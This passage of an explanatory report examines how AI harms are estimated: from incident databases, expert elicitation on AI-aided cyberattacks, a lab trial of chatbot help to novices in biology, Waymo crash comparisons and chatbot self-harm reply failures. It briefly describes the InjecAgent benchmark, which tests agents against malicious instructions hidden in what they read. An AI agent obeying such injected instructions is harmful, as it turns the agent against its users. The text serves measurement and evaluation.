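It would be a mistake to divide the harms that a benchmark predicts by 0.15 to include the rest, because the 15% is a share of published stories. The OECD's news monitor supplied 1,143 of the 1,331 incidents, and journalists are more likely to report a police raid or fake nude images than a child's gradual dependence on a chatbot. The categories also overlap. When Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, Jiao and colleagues counted it as a deployment failure, but a benchmark with child users could have caught it. Two coders agreed only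 moderately on the main failures, and the researchers call these results provisional. They also didn't compare the incidents with the contents of any particular benchmark.

Kumar and colleagues made such a comparison for a security benchmark called InjecAgent. Each of its 1,054 cases tests whether an agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in material it reads. None tests for failures that happen without an attacker, which make up 92 of the registry's records. An agent could pass every case and still delete a customer's database by mistake.

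### When experts supply the factor

For some harms there are hardly any outcomes to study. For example, nobody has good data on how much damage criminals would do with an AI system that can solve a particular hacking exercise, so researchers ask experts to estimate the link between capability and harm. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers invited twenty specialists to estimate one factor in that link, the probability that an attacker would successfully develop and deploy malware with an AI system that could solve exercises of a given difficulty.

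Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to whole crimes. The project, led by the research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has the form

yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

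An attack needs several steps and fails if any one of them does, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of each step. The researchers first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives criminals no real help, using past cases and industry reports. They then took two benchmarks, one of hacking puzzles and one of real software flaws, and ranked the tasks in each by difficulty. For five tasks from each, they asked what each factor would become if criminals had an AI system that could solve that task and all easier ones. They combined the experts' ranges through repeated random draws, as in the Valley fever estimate.

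Suppose 100 gangs make 20 attacks a year each, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage is $20 million. An expert who thinks an AI system would double the number of attacks and raise the success rate to 7.5% would estimate $60 million. An expert who expects a fivefold increase in attacks and a success rate of 10% would estimate $200 million. The estimates can differ this much even if both experts know the system's exact benchmark score.

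Nine human experts worked on one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. They gave estimates, discussed them in an online workshop and then revised them. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a quantity has no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the task, so the experts agreed least about the most capable systems. One expert's answer was a third of the no-AI figure, which implied that AI would make criminals less effective. Another gave the same answer for every task in a benchmark, regardless of difficulty.

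The experts' ranges did not consistently indicate how wrong each expert might be. We might expect an expert who disagrees with everyone else to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured this with a correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and their distance from the group's average, where 1 would mean that ranges widened consistently with distance. The experts' correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

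For the other eight models, which no human panel estimated, the researchers had a language model play five different experts. On the ransomware model, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figures for the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large as the language model's. The results for the other eight models may therefore be too low, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, though nobody knows whether the human estimates were right either.

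The benchmarks are also a doubtful proxy for some of the steps. Neither tests whether an AI system can trick an employee into handing over a password, so the experts had to infer that ability from the system's skill at hacking. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts who disagree can see which factor they disagree about. That seems a reasonable use for figures of this quality.

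### A factor measured in a laboratory

Experts have also worried that chatbots could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested one part of that concern in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. A random half could use the internet and the leading chatbots, with safety filters switched off. The others had the internet without AI. All participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

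The main measure was the share of people who completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, this difference is very weak evidence that chatbots made success less likely. Two more successes in the chatbot group would have put it ahead. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes anything from a large hindrance to a large benefit.

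Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that chatbots make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Even so, a tripling of success looks unlikely for these models and users.

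Before the trial, specialists and forecasters with strong track records predicted success rates of 27% with chatbots and 12% without. At 27%, the chatbot group would have had about 21 successes, more than five times the four observed. The predicted ratio of 2.25 is higher than the trial's estimate of 1.4 but lies within the interval, so the trial doesn't rule it out. An estimate based on the predicted success rates would have been much further off than one based only on their ratio.

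Other proxies would also have been misleading. The models in the trial did well on biology benchmarks, sometimes better than experts, but people who used them had no clear advantage in the laboratory. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the chatbot group got that far, but the group did no better at completing the central tasks. Participants' opinions were no more reliable. Over the eight weeks, people with chatbots came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

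The 1.4 figure describes models from mid-2025. Newer models may help more, especially when used by people with more practice than the participants' four hours of training. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which a real attacker would find difficult. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

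The 1.4 also applies to one task at a time. The researchers' model estimated a gain of only 1.3 for the three central tasks together, whereas assuming a gain of 1.4 at each task and multiplying would give about 2.7. To estimate harm from this, an analyst would still need to know how many people try to make such a virus, how many of them would get that far without AI, and how often a finished virus would infect anyone, none of which the trial measured.

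## Comparing the total with harm done by people: self-driving cars

The virus trial had a comparison group without AI, which most estimates of AI harm lack. Their totals are *gross*: they count the harm in which a system played a part and ignore what people would have done in its place. *Net harm* subtracts that:

net harm = harm with the system − harm that would have happened without it

When a system takes over a task that people would otherwise have done, this becomes

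net harm = exposure × (system's harm rate − human harm rate)

Suppose driverless taxis have 70 injury crashes in 100 million miles, and human drivers would have had 250 on the same trips. The gross harm is 70 crashes, and the net harm is −180, meaning 180 fewer crashes than with human drivers. An insurer who pays the taxis' claims needs the gross figure, while a regulator deciding whether to allow more taxis also needs the net figure.

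Self-driving cars are the best-measured case, because US law requires companies to report their crashes and one operator, Waymo, publishes how many miles its cars drive. In this case the correction factor applies mainly to the crash count for human drivers, who leave far more of their crashes unreported.

### What companies and drivers have to report

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which self-driving software was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Until June 2025 the rule covered almost any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

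Human drivers face a looser reporting rule. They typically have to report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and was $300 in Arizona. Many don't report even when the damage exceeds it. A 2023 federal study found that more than half of US crashes in 2019 were not reported to the police.

Comparing the two records directly therefore makes self-driving cars look worse than they are. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* gives an early example. Waymo's test cars had 14 crashes in about 2.1 million miles between 2010 and 2016, all of them the other driver's fault. A comparison of reported crashes alone still made the cars seem 1.30 times as likely as human drivers to have a minor crash.

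The usual remedy is to multiply the human count to allow for unreported crashes. According to Waymo, the 2023 federal study estimated that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which gives multipliers of 1 ÷ 0.40 = 2.5 and 1 ÷ 0.68 = 1.47. Elsewhere on the same page, Waymo gives the property-damage figure as 69.7%, which implies a multiplier of 3.3. One of the two figures may be a mistake, but using the higher one raises the corrected number of property-damage crashes by about a third.

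### Four answers for minor crashes

Teoh and colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. They compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a human driver from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicate reports, incidents off public roads and events that were not really crashes, which left 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. Their counts and the federal estimates give four different comparisons:

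| Method | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.4 | 4.1 | 83% higher |
| Human crashes multiplied, assuming 60% and 32% unreported | 7.4 | 8.3 | 10% lower |
| Human crashes multiplied, assuming 69.7% and 32% unreported | 7.4 | 10.2 | 27% lower |
| Only Waymo crashes that a person might have reported | 1.3 | 4.1 | 68% lower |

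Only the last row is the researchers' own result. The second and third rows assume that the crashes people fail to report are like the minor ones Waymo reports, and they probably aren't. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Many drivers would not notice such a bump, let alone remember it in a survey.

Teoh and colleagues instead reduced the Waymo count to make it comparable with the human count. They read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 64 of the 372 crashes. The ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate was 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

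That interval accounts for chance but not for errors of judgement, and the companies write the descriptions being judged. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test to reports from every company. Of 512 crashes whose report named a police agency, the model classified 240 as not reportable, nearly always because the description did not mention the police. The IIHS researchers may have missed some crashes for the same reason. But they would have to have missed 139 for Waymo's total to reach about 203 reportable crashes, the number that would match the human rate.

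### Injury crashes with and without the adjustment

Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025) reports its main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have caused and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Waymo's website applies the same criteria for selecting crashes to a longer period, and had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026:

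| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury, adjusted | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Any injury, unadjusted | 183 | 696 | 74% | 70% to 77% |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for uncertainty in the human rates, so they are somewhat too narrow.

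Waymo adjusts only the any-injury comparison for unreported human crashes. Removing the adjustment lowers the reduction in injury crashes only from 82% to 74%, but it lowers the number avoided from 841 to about 510, because the adjustment adds over 300 crashes to the human total and none to Waymo's. The adjustment therefore matters much more for estimating net harm than for judging whether Waymo's cars are safer.

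Including unreported human crashes would only raise the human rate, so they can't explain Waymo's advantage. Missing Waymo crashes could explain it, but Waymo would have to have left out about three quarters of its injury crashes to match even the unadjusted human rate. Companies do sometimes withhold information. NHTSA took action against Waymo's former rival Cruise for failing to fully report a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Consumer Reports also complains in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the amended federal rules do little about under-reporting by companies. Still, hiding more than 500 injury crashes would be very difficult, because the injured people could go to the police, a lawyer or a journalist.

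### Why severe crashes give a firmer comparison

Crashes that cause serious injuries rarely go unreported to the police. If 2% of them did, the multiplier would be 1.02, and doubling the unreported share would raise it to only about 1.04. For property-damage crashes, switching between the two versions of the federal estimate is enough to change the human rate by a third.

The disadvantage is that severe crashes are rare. The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on three Waymo crashes, so three more would lower it to about 90%. Deaths are rarer still. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over that distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could have been nearly three times the human rate. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts have described the rarity of catastrophic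 crashes as a limit of Waymo's data.

An outcome also has to mean the same thing for self-driving cars and human drivers. A tow isn't a reliable sign of a severe crash for a self-driving car, because operators often tow one when its software can't resume driving, however slight the damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. When any tow counted as a sign of severity, the share of serious crashes that involved reversing appeared about ten times as large for self-driving cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the serious group.

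Comparing injuries raises a different problem, because a driverless car may have nobody in it. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that a person might have reported. Jang compared crashes above a severity threshold and found an injury in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

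An estimate of net harm should count the injuries avoided because a car was empty, but a comparison of driving skill should exclude them, since they weren't avoided through better driving.

### The choice of roads and human drivers

Critics object that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. During the IIHS study, the cars also stayed off motorways. Nearly half of their reportable crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, although the speed limit was missing for almost a quarter of the human crashes.

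Both Waymo and IIHS reply by excluding motorways from the human figures. Waymo also adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This is reasonable, because a taxi service spends much of its time in busy districts. In San Francisco, however, the choice of human benchmark makes an enormous difference:

| City | Waymo's human benchmark, without the under-reporting adjustment | IIHS's human rate |
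|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The figures are injury crashes per million miles. The two sources almost agree on Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's figure for San Francisco is 3.6 times IIHS's. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive. IIHS's figure may be too low for those streets. It also depends on federal mileage data that changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error. Waymo's figure depends on the company's model of how risk varies within the city.

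San Francisco supplies about 500 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided. Using IIHS's rate for that city alone gives a much smaller total:

| Human rate for San Francisco | Injury crashes avoided, adjusted | Injury crashes avoided, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's | 841 (82% fewer) | about 510 (74% fewer) |
| IIHS's | about 440 (71% fewer) | about 240 (57% fewer) |

In every case Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the highest estimate of net harm avoided is 3.5 times the lowest.

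The average human driver is also a debatable benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a measure of how people actually drive, and add that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Drivers of recent cars with modern safety features are a stricter benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than the drivers of recent cars, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

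Net harm should be measured against what would have happened without the taxi. Some passengers would have hired a professional driver, who may be safer than average. Others would have taken a bus or stayed at home, and a taxi driving empty to its next passenger may add traffic. If half of Waymo's miles replaced no human driving, the human drivers would have had 512 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the number avoided would fall from 841 to about 330. With Waymo's adjusted benchmark, the benefit disappears only if less than 18% of its miles replaced average human driving.

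### Who wrote the comparison

Waymo has a stake in the result, and it chose which methods to use and which outcomes to publish. In June 2025, it refocused its website on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). There are good statistical reasons for this, as we have seen, but severe outcomes also show some of the largest reductions. Waymo still offers figures for minor crashes as a download, and lists the federal report behind each crash so that others can repeat the analysis.

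The IIHS study is a better answer to this objection, because outsiders chose the human benchmark and judged the crashes. They found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%. They were not fully independent, because the mileage data came from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for studies of this kind. As of July 2026, the study was a preprint and had not passed peer review.

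Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of the rate, so the analysis didn't need the company's mileage. In rear-end crashes above the severity threshold, human drivers hit the car in front as often as they were hit from behind. Self-driving cars hit the car in front only about 12% as often as they were hit. Single-vehicle crashes, in which there is usually nobody else to blame, were 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share of self-driving cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. These results fit the claim that the cars drive well, but they don't measure crashes per mile.

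This evidence doesn't give a rate for companies other than Waymo. Cruise ran cars without a human driver until October 2023 but did not publish comparable mileage. Multiplying Waymo's rate by the miles driven by all self-driving cars would mean assuming that its rivals' cars drive equally well.

### Did crashes per mile fall in 2025?

Mengesha and colleagues estimated 9.4 crashes per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025 across all companies. Neither rate can be compared with the human rate of 4.1, because the human rate includes only crashes reported to the police. The drop from 2024 to 2025 also depends on the mileage figures and on crashes being reported consistently in both years.

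The miles for 2025 are an extrapolation. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Waymo had driven about 170 million miles in total by the end of that year, by drawing a straight line between two of its announcements. To include other companies, they divided this total by Waymo's share of all self-driving miles, for which they averaged two estimates, 49% from mileage and 68% from crash reports.

Waymo later reported 170.7 million miles, so the first step was accurate. The share is less certain. At 49%, the 2025 crash rate is about 4.3 per million miles, and at 68% it is about 7.4. Even if no other company had driven at all, Waymo's 121 million miles in 2025 would put the rate at 8.5, still below 9.4, so an error in the 2025 miles can't explain the fall.

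The crash counts are a bigger problem, because NHTSA changed the reporting rules on 16 June 2025. Companies no longer have to report crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, according to ASA (2025), a trade association for car repairers. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) adds that a company no longer has to report a crash another company has already reported. Both changes would lower the 2025 count even if the cars crashed just as often.

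Duplicate reports had been common. Teoh and colleagues counted 977 incidents in 1,692 reports from 2021 to 2024. For 2024 alone, they found 362 crashes on public roads with the software in control, which would give a rate of 6.4 instead of 9.4. If all 1,021 reports from 2025 were separate crashes of this kind, the rate fell only from 6.4 to 5.4. That assumption is extreme, because the old rules applied for almost half of 2025 and some of the reports must be duplicates or incidents off public roads.

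The damage threshold may have mattered less than it seems. In Jang's counts, severe crashes, meaning those with an airbag deployment or an evident injury, made up 12.4% of the total from 2021 to 2024 and 13.3% from 2025 to August 2026. If the threshold had removed half of the minor crashes, the severe share would have risen to about 22%. Self-driving cars carry expensive sensors on the outside, so even a light knock can cost more than $1,000. But the share could also have stayed low because severe crashes became rarer.

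Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 91% probability that crashes per mile had fallen while miles rose. They assumed that the crash counts were accurate to within about 10%, which is too optimistic given the duplicates and the new rules. The rate probably fell, but by less than the drop from 9.4 to 5.4 implies. Repeating the calculation with only injury and airbag crashes would give a better estimate, because companies had to report those under both sets of rules.

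## Putting a range on the total and deciding whether to publish it

The 91% probability that crashes per mile had fallen depended on how accurate Mengesha and colleagues assumed the crash counts to be. They expressed this assumption as an *uncertainty factor* of 1.1. An uncertainty factor of u means the estimator is 95% confident that the true value lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate times u. For a count of 1,000 with a factor of 2, that range is 500 to 2,000.

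Multiplying and dividing an estimate of total harm by a factor gives a better range than adding and subtracting a fixed amount, because the estimate can be ten times too low but the true total can't be below zero.

### How errors combine

Suppose a database holds 1,000 injuries that people blame on an AI system. The estimator multiplies by 20 for unreported cases, then by 0.3 because she thinks the system caused only 30% of them:

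| Factor | Estimate | Uncertainty factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded injuries | 1,000 | 2 | 500 to 2,000 |
| Multiplier for unreported cases | 20 | 3 | 6.7 to 60 |
| Share the system caused | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 to 0.6 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4.4 | 1,400 to 26,000 |

If the three errors are independent, they will seldom all be large and in the same direction, so the uncertainty factor for the total is smaller than 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. The logarithms of the factors add in squares:

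ln u = √[(ln 3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2)²] = √(1.21 + 0.48 + 0.48) = 1.47

which gives u = 4.4. If the errors always move together, the full factor of 12 applies and the range is 500 to 72,000. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, the factor is 7.7 and the range is about 780 to 46,000.

Errors tend to move together when several factors come from one source, but they can also offset one another. For example, a database that accepts doubtful cases has a higher starting count, but AI systems will have caused a smaller share of those cases. In their formula for automated systems, Srivastava and Sah assume that the chance of failure does not depend on how much the company automates. They concede that it might, since companies may test highly automated systems more carefully, or such systems may handle more decisions and so meet more unusual cases.

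The Valley fever estimate shows how much assuming independent errors can matter. Williams and colleagues gave ranges for three groups of states. Adding up the three lower limits and the three upper limits gives 191,000 to 385,000 cases, while treating the errors as independent gives roughly 222,000 to 341,000. The published national range, 206,000 to 360,000, is narrower than the first and wider than the second, probably because all three groups' estimates rely on the same expert judgement about how many mildly ill people see a doctor, so an error there affects them all.

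### Why the mean is higher than the median

The 6,000 in the example is a median, so the true total is as likely to be above it as below it. The average of the possible totals is higher. If the true total is equally likely to be 3,000 (half the estimate) or 12,000 (double it), the average is 7,500.

For the bell-shaped distribution of logarithms that Mengesha and colleagues use, known as a *log-normal* distribution,

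mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln u ÷ 1.96

The mean is about 8,000 with u = 4.4 and about 13,400 with u = 12. An insurer setting aside money for claims needs the mean, because the rare very high totals cost the most. The median is better for a journalist who wants a typical figure. The choice hardly matters for Valley fever, where an uncertainty factor of about 1.3 puts the mean only 1% above the median.

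### Finding the factor that matters most

The squared logarithms also show where better evidence would help. In the example, they are 1.21 for the multiplier and 0.48 for each of the other two factors, so the multiplier contributes 56% of their sum. A survey that reduced the multiplier's uncertainty factor from 3 to 1.5 would narrow the range to about 2,100 to 17,000. Counting the recorded injuries perfectly would narrow it only to about 1,600 to 22,000.

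This ranking is only as reliable as the uncertainty factors, which are often guesses. Mengesha and colleagues offer no formal method for choosing them. An estimator who is overconfident about a borrowed multiplier will get too narrow a range and may also spend her research budget on the wrong factor.

### Bounds that assume nothing about unreported cases

Analysts can avoid guessing by working out which totals the data rule out. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) did this early in the pandemic, when health authorities had tested only a small part of the population.

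Suppose a company has a million conversations. Its staff read the 10,000 that users complained about and find dangerous answers in 400 of them. Anywhere from none to all of the other 990,000 could also contain dangerous answers, so the total lies between 400 and 990,400. The range is so wide because we can't infer anything about the unread conversations from the 10,000 unless we assume some connection between them. Reading another 10,000 would barely narrow the range, since 980,000 would remain unread.

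The range narrows a great deal if we assume that unread conversations are no more likely to be dangerous than those that drew complaints. At most 4% of the million are then dangerous, and the upper limit falls to 40,000. Even this modest assumption could be wrong for some harms, because users who don't know they have been misled won't complain.

Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones, because doctors mostly tested people with symptoms. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, so without this assumption the range for the share infected would have been at least 99.5 percentage points wide. They also assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. Together, the two assumptions gave a range of 0.1% to 51.7%. The upper limit is the roughly 19.5% of tests that were positive plus 40% of the 80.5%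 that were negative.

That range is still very wide, but bounds can be informative. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died, but under the same assumptions, the death rate among everyone infected was at most 8.6%.

Manski and Molinari think it is misguided to publish a single figure that rests on poorly justified assumptions. They also object to the common practice of trying several strong assumptions and reporting the spread of results, because all of the assumptions may be unrealistic. The same criticism applies to guessed uncertainty factors. But a regulator can do little with a range of 400 to 990,400. A sensible compromise is to publish the assumption-free minimum alongside the narrower range and state which assumption narrowed it.

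### Rebuilding an estimate of failed conversations about self-harm

The estimate of self-harm conversations by Mengesha and colleagues has come up several times, and it is a good one to take apart because they publish their inputs. They put the number of failed US conversations at about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. For each week,

failed conversations = US users × 0.15% × share of undesired replies

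The number of US users is estimated by multiplying ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide by 18%, the assumed American share, and dividing by ChatGPT's share of visits to the main chatbots. For January 2024 this gives 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75, or 34 million. By December 2025 ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users and a smaller share of visits, which gives 243 million.

Filling in the months between with straight lines comes close to the published totals:

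| Period | Average weekly US users | Conversations seeking support | Undesired replies | Failed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 54 million | 4.2 million | 60% | 2.51 million |
| January–July 2025 | 121 million | 5.5 million | 60% | 3.30 million |
| August–September 2025 | 188 million | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.49 million |
| October–December 2025 | 227 million | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.35 million |

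The three periods of 2025 add up to 4.1 million. In this reconstruction, failed conversations peak at about 640,000 in July 2025 and then fall to about 120,000 a month in the last quarter, slightly fewer than in January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues describe the total as increasing, which is true of the yearly sums, but their inputs imply that the monthly number fell by more than 80% after July. They acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within a period.

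The estimate of 243 million users is almost as large as the 249 million US adults who use the internet, by Mengesha and colleagues' figures. Yet NPR reported in August 2026 only that over half of surveyed US adults had ever used a chatbot. Some of the gap may arise because a person who uses three chatbots counts three times, which isn't necessarily wrong when the aim is to count conversations. The fixed 18% American share is also doubtful, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes an increasingly global user base. If the American share fell, the estimate for 2025 is too high.

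Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure from October 2025 to every week of 2024 and 2025, so their estimate of conversations seeking support rises from 4 million to 12 million only because the number of users triples. The real share may have risen or fallen. OpenAI found that people use ChatGPT more often over time, which gives each user more chances in a week to mention suicide. But in a survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues, the number of US adults who had used chatbots for health information only doubled from 2024 to 2025, so personal problems may have become a smaller part of what people discuss. If the share was above about 0.25% in 2024, the number of failed conversations fell the next year instead of rising.

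The 0.15% is also too narrow for the question, because it leaves out people who seek help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm but show no explicit sign of suicidal planning or intent.

The rates of undesired replies come from OpenAI's deliberately hard test conversations, which OpenAI says don't represent ordinary use. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that the company made a similar objection to outside testing when it rejected Common Sense Media's finding that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably suggest a crisis hotline.

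The 20% and 8% are close to OpenAI's automated scores, which imply 23% undesired replies for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and 9% for the October version. The 60% for the earlier period, when GPT-4o was the usual model, is harder to support. Clinicians who compared replies to hard conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, but going from 60% to 8% is an 87% drop. If the 8% is right and the clinicians' comparison holds, GPT-4o's rate was about 17%, and the total for 2024 falls from 2.5 million to 0.7 million. The total therefore depends heavily on the 60%, although this doesn't establish that 17% is correct, because the clinicians' comparison and the automated test used different sets of conversations.

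**One company for all.** Mengesha and colleagues assumed that every other chatbot failed as often as ChatGPT and improved at the same time. Anthropic has published its own results for Claude, which show how hard it is to give even a single model one failure rate:

| Test | Inappropriate replies, Opus 4.1 | Inappropriate replies, Opus 4.5 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 2.8% | 1.4% | 50% |
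| Longer conversations | 44% | 14% | 68% |
| Continuing real conversations begun by older models | 64% | 9% | 86% |

Opus 4.1's failure rate was 23 times as high on the last test as on the first. Anthropic designed the last test to see whether a model can recover from a conversation that has already gone wrong, so its result doesn't measure the failure rate in normal use. But there is no obvious reason to prefer the 2.8% either.

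The assumption about other companies affects the 2024 total only moderately. ChatGPT had more than two thirds of the visits, so the total would be less than a third lower even if no other chatbot had failed. The assumption matters more for late 2025, when the estimate applies OpenAI's improvements to every chatbot. If the others had stayed at 60%, the 2025 total would be 5.3 million instead of 4.1 million. Companion apps such as Character.AI are a particular concern because their designers make them agreeable and many of their users are teenagers.

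### A range for the 2024 total

Mengesha and colleagues gave their harm totals an uncertainty factor of 2, which implies a range of 1.2 to 4.8 million for 2024. That range looks too narrow. Suppose instead that the true failure rate in ordinary use was between 5% and 60%, a range with a geometric midpoint of 17% and an uncertainty factor of 3.5. Suppose also that the 0.15% has a factor of 3 and the number of users a factor of 1.5. These factors are judgements, but each reflects a problem described above.

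The central estimate is about 720,000 failed conversations. If the errors are independent, they combine to a factor of 5.5, which gives a range of 130,000 to 4 million. The published 2.4 million is within that range but towards the top. If the errors are correlated, the factor is about 16 and the range is roughly 50,000 to 11 million.

Independence seems the better assumption. A classifier with a broad definition of suicidal conversations would flag more of them, but the extra ones would probably be milder and easier to answer well. An error that raised the first factor would tend to lower the failure rate, so the two effects would partly cancel.

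### Trends and levels

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends can be trustworthy even when totals are not, because a bias that stays the same cancels when one year is divided by another. If each estimate equals the true total times a bias b, then

estimated change = true change × (b in year 2 ÷ b in year 1)

An estimate that is five times too high in both years still gives the right percentage change. This is a good reason to prefer trends to totals when somebody has measured the same thing in the same way twice, as with complaints to a single agency under unchanged rules.

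However, using the same method twice doesn't guarantee the same bias. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) compares two measurements of how often people use ChatGPT to seek information. Both used the same classifier instructions and covered roughly the same year from July 2024. The share rose from 14% to 24% in a paper by OpenAI and Harvard researchers, but only from 16.7% to 18.3% in OpenAI's later data series. The paper sampled one message from each conversation, while the later series samples individual messages, so a change in conversation length could affect one series more than the other.

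Cancellation helps the self-harm estimate less than it might seem to, because nobody measured the 0.15% twice and so there is no pair of measurements whose biases could cancel. The researchers calculated failed conversations by multiplying exposure by the rate of undesired replies, so dividing the result by exposure returns that rate. It falls from 60% in 2024 to an average of about 33% in 2025, a drop of 44%. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore restates OpenAI's test scores.

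The bias in those tests probably does change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built its tests around cases that existing models handled badly. A new model tends to look better on such cases even if it fails just as often on others. In OpenAI's comparison of hard tests with actual use, described earlier, the tests correctly predicted the direction of change in only 7 of 13 clear cases. The size of the improvement also varies between tests. From August to October 2025, undesired replies fell by about 61% on the automated test of self-harm conversations, but unsafe replies fell by 47% and 44% on the two self-harm tests in the addendum.

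OpenAI's estimate of a 65% fall after its updates is somewhat better evidence for the direction of change, because OpenAI describes improvements in real conversations as well as in tests. The estimate supports a fall late in 2025 but doesn't show how GPT-4o compared with the first version of GPT-5.

### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues gave 58.6% weight to the conclusion that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. To get this figure, they repeatedly drew random values for harm and exposure in each year, using uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, and calculated the trends each time. They ignored changes smaller than about 5%.

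With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws, rises in 14% and stays flat in 4%. The researchers then penalize uncertainty about the direction by subtracting the rising share from the falling share, which leaves about 69% when calculated from the unrounded figures. They split that between falling and rising in proportion to their shares of the draws. Falling gets 58.6%, rising gets about 10%, and the remaining 31% goes to "unclassifiable". The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that harm per conversation fell.

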